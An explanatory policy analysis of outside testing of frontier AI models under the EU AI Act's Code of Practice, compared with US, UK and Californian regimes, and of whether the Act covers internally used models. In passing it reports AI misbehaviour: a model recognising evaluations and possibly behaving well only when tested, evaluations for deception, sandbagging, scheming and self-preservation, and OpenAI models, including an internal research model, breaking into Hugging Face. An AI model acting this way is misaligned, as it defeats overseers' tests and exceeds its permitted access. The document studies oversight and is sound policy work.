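In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers' disclosures with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code. Five of the eight reported some outside testing:

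- OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, on subjects from biological weapons to deception.
- Anthropic named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both looked for signs of misalignment, such as scheming or attempts at self-preservation.
- Google gave at least one evaluator between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not name any of them.
- xAI told the institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4, in one case for more than five weeks. It did not name them either.
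- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had worked with a research academy under China's industry ministry on "general safety issues".

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Llama 4 and R1 came out before the EU duties began in August 2025, so the comparison partly reflects what developers did without those duties.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and added Mistral. The table below combines its findings with the Commission's list of signatories. The last column covers the public training-data summaries that the Act requires whether or not a company signs the Code. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports which developers had published one by August. Except for Moonshot's, the models in the table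 are the ones the institute assessed, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Meta and others have since released stronger models.

| Developer and model | Safety chapter | Outside evaluators named, and what they tested | Training-data summaries for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Signed | UK AI Security Institute (cyber abilities, signs of misalignment) | Published separately for each model |
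| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Signed | Apollo Research (deception, sandbagging); SecureBio (biology); Irregular (cyber); UK AI Security Institute (cyber); US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (biology, cyber) | Published for some models; none found for the later GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Signed | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis (between them, all four risks that the Code names) | Published for whole families of models |
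| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Signed | None named | Published for Grok |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Refused | Apollo Research (deception, loss of control); Irregular (cyber); SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design (biosecurity); Scale AI and Handshake AI (safeguards) | Not reported |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Signed | None named | Published separately for each model |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not signed | None named | None found |
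| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Not signed | Not assessed | None found |

Signing the Code is a poor predictor of how much outside testing a developer discloses. Meta refused to sign, yet it reported eight evaluators for Muse Spark after reporting none for Llama 4. xAI and Mistral signed but named no evaluators. In the institute's overall ranking, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last.

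Mistral may still have complied with the Code, because Large 3 may fall below the systemic-risk category or qualify for an exemption. The company may also have used evaluators without saying so publicly. The decline at xAI could also be a decline in disclosure. xAI described its testing in the institute's 2025 survey but did not return the 2026 one.

Z.ai did return it, and said that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5, which is less than it had done for its earlier model. None of the other eight developers said as clearly that they had gone without outside testing.

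### Meta's testing without the Code

Meta changed its approach in April 2026, when it updated its safety framework and promised to publish reports explaining its risk assessments, its reasons for releasing a model and where its evaluations fell short. These reports overlap with the Code's Model Report, but anyone can read them.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes a finding that a company might have preferred not to publish. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo Research recorded the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" it had observed. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. Meta investigated further and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

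Irregular, the firm that ran the cyber tests, confirmed its part independently in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular describes the work as the start of a collaboration with Meta and says it used two of its own test suites, one of which simulates multi-stage attacks.

Some of Meta's other evaluators might not count as independent under the Code, which rules out financial dependence on the provider. Scale AI tested whether Muse Spark would refuse harmful requests. Meta paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Meta did not tell the institute about its financial or commercial ties to any of the eight.

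As a non-signatory, Meta does not need to meet the Code's definition, but outside testing could still help it show the AI Office that it complies with the Act. Meta may also have had domestic reasons for such testing. In September 2026, Meta and xAI were among the companies that joined a White House commitment on independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

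### How the tests compare with the Code

The Code asks for an outside evaluation of each systemic risk. Of the developers in the table, only Google reported one for harmful manipulation. Anthropic also named no outside evaluator for biological risks, although government researchers in Britain examined Opus 4.7 for cyber abilities and misalignment. These gaps do not prove a breach, because the developers may have claimed exemptions in Model Reports that the public does not see.

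Google's testing has moved closer to the Code's terms. In 2025 its unnamed evaluators covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, weapons and "societal risk". A year later the company named its evaluators, and the subjects they tested matched the Code's four risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the same categories, with sections on loss of control, cyber abilities, harmful manipulation and the weapons risks, though xAI says it made the assessment under its own framework.

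Developers give evaluators less time than the Code's example of 20 business days, or four weeks. The longest continuous access that any evaluator received from OpenAI or Google was between two and three weeks. This was a reduction for Google, whose longest period in the 2025 comparison was at least three weeks. These are maximums, so other evaluators may have had much less.

Even four weeks would be too short for some useful studies. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial to test whether novices using models including Gemini 2.5 Pro did better at laboratory work relevant to a biological threat than novices with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the study and paid part of the cost. A developer could hardly repeat such a trial for each release, and Google's system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention one.

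The kind of access evaluators get looks better. OpenAI and Meta both let them use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no filters and isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also shared chains of thought with evaluators who needed them, and Anthropic shared them with the British institute. Google switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject, but the model itself may still tend to refuse.

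The Code requires providers to get evaluators' permission before storing test data. OpenAI's practice is looser. It offers not to keep evaluators' questions and the model's answers if evaluators ask and if this is technically feasible, which it is not for some new models. Google told the institute that it did not log or keep this material, though evaluators sometimes agreed to share it so that Google could fix problems.

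Developers also keep considerable control over what the public learns. OpenAI has the final say on which findings go into its system cards, and evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. They can publish freely if they rerun the tests on the released model. OpenAI pays some evaluators but never makes payment depend on the result. Three evaluators it worked with (METR and the British and American government institutes) have no financial ties to it.

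All this evidence comes from what companies chose to disclose. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena argues that even the AI Office lacks an important kind of information, because developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to report these as decisions. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises, including the think tank The Future Society, also object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to gain the ability to check evaluation results itself.

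### Safety documents for the world and for regulators

American developers have generally described their testing in documents meant for readers worldwide. Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that the card includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute. It also says that some of the card's headline results depend on internal methods, large computing budgets or versions of the model that outsiders cannot use, which is common in the industry. Readers in the EU therefore get the same information as readers elsewhere and have the same difficulty checking it.

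A developer may give Europe evidence in the Model Report that a public document would have to leave out, such as details that could help someone build a weapon. But most of the work behind the report is the same as the work behind public documents, as OpenAI's approach to the Code suggests. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, the company published an account of how its existing safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

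Safety frameworks, in which a developer explains in advance how it will assess and limit risks, can also meet several governments' requirements. METR, an evaluation organisation, wrote a template to help companies comply. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU Code. In November, METR added the requirements of SB 53, a Californian law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, and marked the passages by source. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) still takes most of its structure from the Code. The Californian rules needed only limited additions, including reports on the risks of models that a company uses internally.

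In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it does voluntarily. This separates legal requirements from voluntary commitments and does not set different standards for Californians and Europeans. But the separation would make it easier to weaken the voluntary policy without changing the compliance framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to certain danger levels.

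Some companies have published a framework without signing the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Five of them (Meta, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Magic) are not among the Code's signatories.

### Missing training-data summaries

The training-data summaries are a useful comparison because they are public, so outsiders can check whether a developer has complied with the Act. The AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, not counting models whose providers have until 2027 to comply. On this preliminary count, providers had published about two-thirds of the required summaries.

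Those that existed were often poor. The lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but not which version. None listed the websites they had scraped themselves, although the official template asks for this.

The summaries were also hard to find. The lab says it came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documents about its models. These documents for Europe were separate from the ones that customers read.

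OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. It may not have to publish one for Sol if Luna is Sol's base model and the two are similar enough, but OpenAI intends to treat such models as separate in future. A similar question arises in testing when a developer argues that a new model is close enough to an old one to need no external evaluation, but in that case the public cannot see that an evaluation is missing.

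The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei or Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 reportedly rivals the larger American models. Publishing a summary takes little work and reveals little, so a company that doesn't publish one is unlikely to be arranging weeks of external testing to satisfy the EU. Chinese developers could be testing for other reasons, as Z.ai did with the state academy.

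Some Chinese companies may expect to benefit from the Act's exemption for open models, since many of them publish their weights. Constantin explains that a genuinely free and open model is exempt from some of the documentation that Article 53 requires. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk category. Meta had not decided by October whether to publish the weights of its latest flagship, Muse Wonder. If Muse Wonder falls into that category, Meta will have to evaluate it whether or not it publishes the weights.

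### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

The best-known exclusion of Europe by a large developer came before the AI Act's duties applied and had more to do with privacy law. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Axios reported that the company's problem was how to train on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The terms for Llama 4, in April 2025, still denied people living in the EU and companies based there the right to use the model, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on it.

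Tencent went further with Hunyuan-A13B, a smaller language model released in June 2025. Its licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent could have excluded the EU to avoid the AI Act, but the United Kingdom has no equivalent law, so the company must have had another reason as well.

Since August 2025, Europeans have also waited for products built on frontier models. Meta launched its personal assistant, the Muse agent, in September 2026. It reached the EU on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). Vegvari's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (2026) reports that the United States and Canada received it first. An agent that books trips and searches a user's saved videos also raises questions under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, so the AI Act did not necessarily cause the gap of about three months.

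The model underneath such a product can be released on a different schedule. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers could start using that model through Meta's programming interface on 12 October, while users of the Muse agent had to wait for it. The duty to arrange external testing applies to the model, so a late European launch of an app provides little evidence about whether the developer delayed the model for evaluators.

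The US government caused the most dramatic delays of 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do, and released the model to the public on 9 July. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #77*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) link both interventions to official concern about the models' capabilities. EU law played no part in these delays, which affected most customers, including those in Europe.

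No frontier developer appears to have delayed a model's release in Europe to give external evaluators time to finish. The leading American companies have mostly used the same testing across markets, describing the results in one public document and adding a separate Model Report or training-data summary for the EU. Mistral and xAI fit this pattern only nominally, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published almost nothing to show that they follow it.

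External evaluations have been short, and no developer has yet had to choose publicly between delaying a model's release everywhere until evaluators finish and delaying it only in Europe.

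## Is EU law the cause of worldwide testing?

The leading American developers mostly use the same outside tests for every market, but they began using outside testers before the EU expected them to. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described tests by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. That July, the journalists O'Brien and Miller reported that seven companies had promised the White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", though the companies did not specify who the auditors would be. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Charnock and colleagues note that these commitments also cover external evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice followed more than a year later.

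Showing a Brussels effect therefore takes more than showing a common worldwide practice. EU law must lead developers to test more, or differently, for customers outside the EU than they otherwise would, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Other governments, customers, insurers and the developers' own policies also encourage testing. If US and EU pressure were each enough to produce the same testing, removing either one would change nothing, and the EU would seem to have no influence even though its rules were sufficient.

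### Who else wants outside testing

In the United States, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. The scheme can build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had voluntary agreements to test models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

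Companies can find it hard to decline a government's invitation. The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in the same month as the order. On 24 June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord creates no legal duty, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

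The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it also depends on invitations and agreements. California's SB 53 creates legal duties, but they concern disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

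| Source of pressure | What it does about outside testing | Main risks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Requires it of signatories, with exemptions | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| US executive order | Invites testing by the government | Cyber |
| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Invite testing by the government | Cyber, biological, chemical |
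| White House accord | Signatories pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Cyber, biological, chemical; models hacking on their own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Invites testing by the government | Cyber, biological, chemical; loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Requires disclosure only | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires disclosure only | Similar to California's |

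Pressure from customers and insurers seems weaker so far. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that users, investors and insurers are among those who need a reliable way to check developers' safety claims. But to get more companies audited, they recommend that governments decide which AI risks insurers may exclude and include audits in public purchasing rules. These recommendations suggest that buyers and insurers do not yet insist on audits.

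Lawsuits may matter sooner. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and before its stock market listing Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to defend its safety work in an American court has a reason, apart from EU law, to get an outside opinion on that work.

### When did practice change?

The public record shows no jump in outside testing around August 2025, when one should have appeared if the EU duties had caused a sudden change. Evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The longest period of access Google gave evaluators later shrank, and xAI stopped reporting outside tests.

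Meta, which began reporting outside evaluators with Muse Spark, is the main exception, but SB 53 had taken effect by then. That law requires disclosure, so some of the increase since January 2026 may come from companies reporting tests they would have run anyway.

The lack of a jump does not rule out EU influence, since developers saw a first draft of the Code in 2024 and may have prepared early. But early preparation cannot explain the tests of GPT-4, because the EU had not yet agreed on any rules for general-purpose models in early 2023.

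Practice changed far more after August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Unfortunately for anyone trying to identify the cause, much else happened within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| August | The US government finalises its voluntary testing framework |
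| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| September | Anthropic pledges to embed outside evaluators in the company |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access |
| 31 December | Deadline for the accord's signatories to hire outside auditors |

*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) gives the date of the American framework, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the December deadline.

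The companies' own explanations mostly suggest that EU law is not the cause. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) introduces METR's new access by citing the company's September pledge and the White House accord. This choice may be selective, since an American developer has political reasons to credit its own government. But Anthropic had already shown that it was willing to credit EU law in public when its August announcement of the text watermark named the AI Act as the reason.

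The security incidents could also have caused both the new testing and the EU's scrutiny. Duball describes the Hugging Face break-in as the event that set off the latest push for safety, and the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. In that case, developers might have started hiring evaluators as EU enforcement intensified, even if neither had influenced the other.

The new arrangements also go beyond what the Code requires, so a developer that wanted only to satisfy the AI Office would not need them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. A team that tests one model for a month and then leaves could meet the Code's clause on external evaluation.

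### Which risks do outsiders test?

Every regime in the first table covers cyber risks, and most cover biological ones, so an outside test of a model's hacking skills could be a response to any of these regimes. A test for harmful manipulation is better evidence of EU influence because the Code specifies that risk and the American regimes do not. The British institute could also have prompted such a test, since it has published research on how well chatbots change people's political opinions, but its published tests of new models have concentrated on other dangers.

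If EU law were driving the choice of tests, several signatories should by now have hired outsiders to study manipulation. Of the developers that the Future of Life Institute compared, only Google reported such a test. Google also added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code's publication. That timing is consistent with EU influence, but outsiders had already examined "societal risk" for Google, which may have included manipulation.

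OpenAI had moved the other way in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, tracks most closely. Three months later it agreed to sign the Code, but it reported no outside test of manipulation for GPT-5.5. On the public evidence, signing the Code did not lead to an outside test that the company had little interest in.

OpenAI may still have complied, either because an exemption applied or because it could not find a qualified team. Manipulation is hard to test because evaluators need human volunteers or a convincing substitute, and few firms specialise in such testing.

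This evidence also shows little about how long or how thoroughly outsiders test the subjects that all the regimes share. The EU might have improved a biological evaluation that the developer would have commissioned anyway. If developers gave evaluators the time and the control over test data that the Code describes, that would suggest its influence even in a test of cyber abilities, but OpenAI still falls short on both.

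### Do signatories test more than others?

Meta is the most useful comparison because it sells throughout Europe but refused to sign the Code. Its long list of evaluators for Muse Spark suggests that signing does not determine whether a company uses external testing. Meta had disclosed these evaluators by early June, before the White House publicly pressed it to join the American reviews and months before the accord, so neither explains the change.

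Article 55 of the EU AI Act might be the cause of worldwide testing. It binds developers whether or not they signed the Code of Practice, so comparing Meta, which did not sign, with Google, which did, can show what the Code adds but not what the Act does. No developer with large EU sales is exempt from the Act. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have the least external testing to show, but besides being less exposed to EU law than Google, they have no comparable agreements with the American government and have different customers and investors.

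Disclosure of outside evaluators matches the 2023 White House pledge more closely than it matches the Code. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all made the pledge, and all four named outside evaluators for their models in the 2026 comparison. Only three of the five Code signatories in the comparison did so. The other two, xAI and Mistral, were not among the seven companies that made the 2023 pledge.

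With so few companies, this could easily be a coincidence. The four are also among the richest developers, and companies that already wanted outside testing may have been the most willing to promise it. The promise could mean little, since Meta made it and two years later released Llama 4 without reporting any outside tests.

### Could the EU be preventing a retreat?

EU law might matter most when developers want to cut back on outside testing. A company can start such testing because it is worried about its models, or because a president asks, and later lose interest when a competitor launches first. Voluntary policies are easy to weaken, as several developers have done with their promises to pause. The White House accord depends on companies keeping their word, and Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. But a signatory of the Code that stopped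 using outside testers would have to justify this to a regulator that can impose fines.

This would still count as a Brussels effect if the developer kept testing models for everyone, but it would be almost undetectable while testing practice was stable or improving. In 2026 every major American developer had several reasons to test, so the EU's contribution would become visible only if some of the other reasons disappeared.

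If a future US administration let its testing agreements lapse, developers' responses could show whether EU law was keeping testing in place. It would be good evidence of this if developers replaced the government's biological tests with outside ones for models sold in the EU, while companies without European customers did not. A record of one decision would be more direct evidence, for example if the AI Office learned that a developer had planned to cut its evaluators' access from 15 days to five, and restored the 15 days after the Office objected.

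The few retreats from outside testing so far do not show whether EU law is what sustains it. Z.ai chose not to have GLM-5 tested externally, as one would expect of a company that has not signed the Code. But xAI, a signatory, may have cut back too. If it still used outside evaluators and only stopped reporting it, EU law may be preventing a real retreat. If it stopped outside testing without a valid exemption, the Code has failed to prevent one.

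A developer can also keep outside testing but give evaluators less time, as Google seems to have done, and the Code does not clearly forbid this.

### Can one evaluation serve several regulators?

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU's influence on testing worldwide depends on making its evaluations and reports cheap to reuse in other countries. If satisfying the AI Office costs less than preparing separate evidence for each country, companies will adopt the EU's format even where no law requires it. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Governments that want their own AI industry may pay more for a national scheme that trains local evaluators.

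Reuse would save time as well as money. The American order allows up to 30 days of government access, and the Code suggests about 28 days for outside evaluators. Testing in sequence could take 58 days, while testing the same version of the model at the same time would take 30. Sharing results would also keep the two teams from repeating basic tests.

Christoph wants each Model Report to include a standard summary of the model version tested, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the statistics and the risks covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own requirements. Governments would not have to agree on how much risk to accept or recognise one another's approvals, and evaluators could still use different methods. Without a common format, a company might prepare a separate package for each of five regulators.

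Several groups have proposed parts of such a system. Christoph describes a plan by researchers at the think tank RAND for an EU task force on evaluation standards. It would look for tests that measure what they are supposed to, predict behaviour in real use, give the same result when repeated, and carry over to other jurisdictions. A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness.

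To make access comparable, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and substantial information about it. At the highest, they have full access to both. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence in an audit of a whole company. They consider the lowest the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. They also want an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to supervise them.

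Governments can agree on a common format through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, the United States and Japan. The UK coordinates the network in 2026 and has committed to documenting best practice. If the AI Office adopted a format from the network, developers might follow it worldwide, but the EU would be only one source of the format, much as Crum's theory predicts.

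Secrecy is a serious obstacle to using American tests elsewhere, because another regulator cannot judge whether a test meets its own standard without knowing what the test involved. The American benchmarks for cyber abilities are classified, so a developer could hardly attach the full results to a report for the AI Office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released the text of the framework it finalised in August.

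Companies also keep some evaluation evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. A regulator in Ottawa that read only the public version would have to trust METR's judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A developer may agree to give the full report to the AI Office, which can demand documents, but not to a government without that power.

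Regulators may also disagree about who counts as independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude organisations that have other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. The White House might accept Accenture as an outside auditor under the accord, while the AI Office would have to consider whether it was financially dependent on Anthropic.

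Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A regulator that receives a report written three months earlier for a launch in another country would first have to check whether it still describes the model on sale.

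## What follows for models released outside the EU

Someone in Nairobi who uses an American chatbot has no rights under the AI Act. But if the developer sells the same model in Europe, EU law may be the reason outsiders tested it. How much that user benefits depends on where and when the developer releases the model.

The duties to test depend mainly on when a company first supplies a model in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets this rule, though the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently. A company can supply a model through an API, a cloud service, a mobile app or a download, or by copying it onto a customer's own machines.

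### A worldwide launch on one day

If a developer that has signed the Code of Practice launches a model everywhere at once, external evaluators must test it before the launch unless an exemption applies. A user in Nairobi then gets a model with the same weights the evaluators tested, and the developer can fix any faults they find before anyone uses it. Judging by practice so far, the evaluators will have had less than three weeks and may not have covered all four of the Code's main risks.

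The European Commission will probably know about a frontier model long before Kenya's government, which may first hear of it from the launch announcement. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

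### A later launch in the EU

Suppose the developer launches in the United States and Kenya in April, and in the EU in May, once the evaluators have finished. The Act does not require testing for the April customers, who get any fixes from the evaluation late or not at all.

When a model is released elsewhere first, its use there provides evidence for the European launch. The Code requires signatories to consider serious incidents when they assess a model, so if an attack involving the model occurs in Kenya in April, it should affect the safeguards that Europeans get in May.

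Blocking European accounts is not enough to keep a model out of the EU for that month. Suppose a Texas company builds the model into an accounting app in April and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market and its developer to be the provider, even though the developer supplied it only in Texas. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", both for the model and for products that others build on it. If the Texas company sells its app in Spain anyway, it becomes the model's provider itself.

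A developer that delays its European launch has to impose the same delay on its business customers, many of whom sell worldwide. This raises the cost of separate regional launches and makes a single launch after testing more attractive.

### A model sold only outside the EU

A developer can use the same kind of exclusion permanently. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes this as a possible safe harbour for developers that do not want to enter the EU market. It adds that the guidelines do not explain how to declare the exclusion. Since terms of use may not be enough on their own, a cautious developer would also block European users and require its business customers to do the same.

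If a model is not released in the EU, any outside testing would depend on the developer's own policies, its customers and the governments of the countries where it sells the model. A company that sells other models in the EU might use its existing contracts with evaluators for this one too, but a company with no European business has no such contracts and no reason under EU law to arrange them. This is the largest gap in protection for people in countries where local or Chinese models are popular.

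### Open weights that exclude the EU

The guidelines count a model as placed on the market when a developer uploads it to a public website for direct download. They do not specify whether a licence that excludes the EU is enough to avoid this if people there can still download the weights. A developer that also blocked downloads from the EU would have a stronger case that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

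Partial exclusions are riskier. An exclusion like Meta's for Llama 4 would probably fail under the guidelines because it still let Europeans use products built on the model, and an exclusion has to cover those products too. Tencent's blanket exclusion for Hunyuan-A13B comes closer to what the Commission describes.

If the exclusion holds, a company in Lyon that sells a product built on the weights becomes the provider of the model. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the company has to evaluate a model it did not train, probably without detailed records of the training data. The Code allows small signatories to ask the AI Office for help finding and supporting outside evaluators. If someone in Lyon only uses the model at home, there may be no provider with a duty to test it.

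EU law is therefore unlikely to cause any testing before such a release. Afterwards, researchers anywhere can examine the weights without the developer's permission and see more of the model's internal workings than most hired evaluators do. But by then the developer can't recall the copies.

### A model used only inside the company

Companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Developers can use internal models to write software or help train the next model, and may never release them.

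The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the legal status of these models an urgent question. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. In a September Lawfare article, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites this finding and argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house.

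The case against applying the Act rests on its wording. Article 2 covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, which are the products built on models, it also covers "putting into service", including a company's own use of a system in the EU. It does not mention putting models into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

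Pistillo, who works for the evaluator Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that companies use internally, but gives several arguments that it does. Developers seldom use a model on its own. They connect it to tools and data, which makes it part of an AI system, and under recital 97 a model counts as being on the market once its provider puts such a system into service. Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded these models, it would cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised AI but not of its most powerful models.

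The Act separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at making products. A model that helps build a future commercial chatbot might not qualify.

Both sides can cite recital 97. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it exempts a company's own model when used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which could mean that the internal exemption never applies to them. But the recital then repeats that the definition leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market, and a recital cannot override the Act's articles.

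The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company uses to screen job applicants in Paris would therefore be covered. If engineers in California use a model to maintain a chatbot sold in Europe, coverage depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "essential". A model used only for research experiments in California is the least likely to be covered, unless the company later sells it in the EU.

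The Code's wording supports Andrš's view up to a point. Signatories must have a safety framework that covers the models they develop or are "using", as well as those they sell. The glossary defines use to include the signatory's own use. Signatories may continue to use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. When they launch a model, their Model Report must describe how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

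The Code requires the full assessment, including outside evaluators, only before a model goes on sale in the EU. Until then, a company can run lighter tests with its own staff. If it never launches the model, it may never need outside evaluators or a Model Report. Even if the Act covers internal models, the Code would have to change to clearly require outsiders to test them.

California's SB 53 is more explicit than EU law about internal use, requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. It may therefore matter more than EU law for the most powerful models that developers use internally.

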